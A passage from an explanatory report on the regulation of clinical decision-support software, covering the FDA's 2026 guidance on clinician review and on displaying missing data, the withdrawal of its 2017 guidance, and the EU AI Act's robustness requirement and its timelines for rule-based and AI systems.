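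FDA issued its current guidance on decision-support software (FDA, 2026) on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. Such software stays outside device regulation only if it meets four criteria, the last of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA recommends that developers state what data the software needs and how good the data must be, summarize how they validated the software, and have the output show the clinician any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". The potassium alert described earlier would not follow the last recommendation if it showed the same empty screen for a missing kidney result as for a healthy one.

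FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review, so such software remains a device. For non-urgent software, the advice about showing bad data applies mainly to developers who want to stay outside device regulation, and FDA will not normally have examined their software before hospitals use it.

The agency has also withdrawn some advice on validation. On January 7, 2026, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance it issued three weeks later still lists the 2017 guidance among FDA's existing policies.

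The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

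Some rule-based software may be exempt from the duty. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, but includes those that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. A program like MYCIN, which chained rules together to reach a diagnosis, would probably count as AI. The naive oxygen program probably would not, although Europe's medical device rules would still apply to it.
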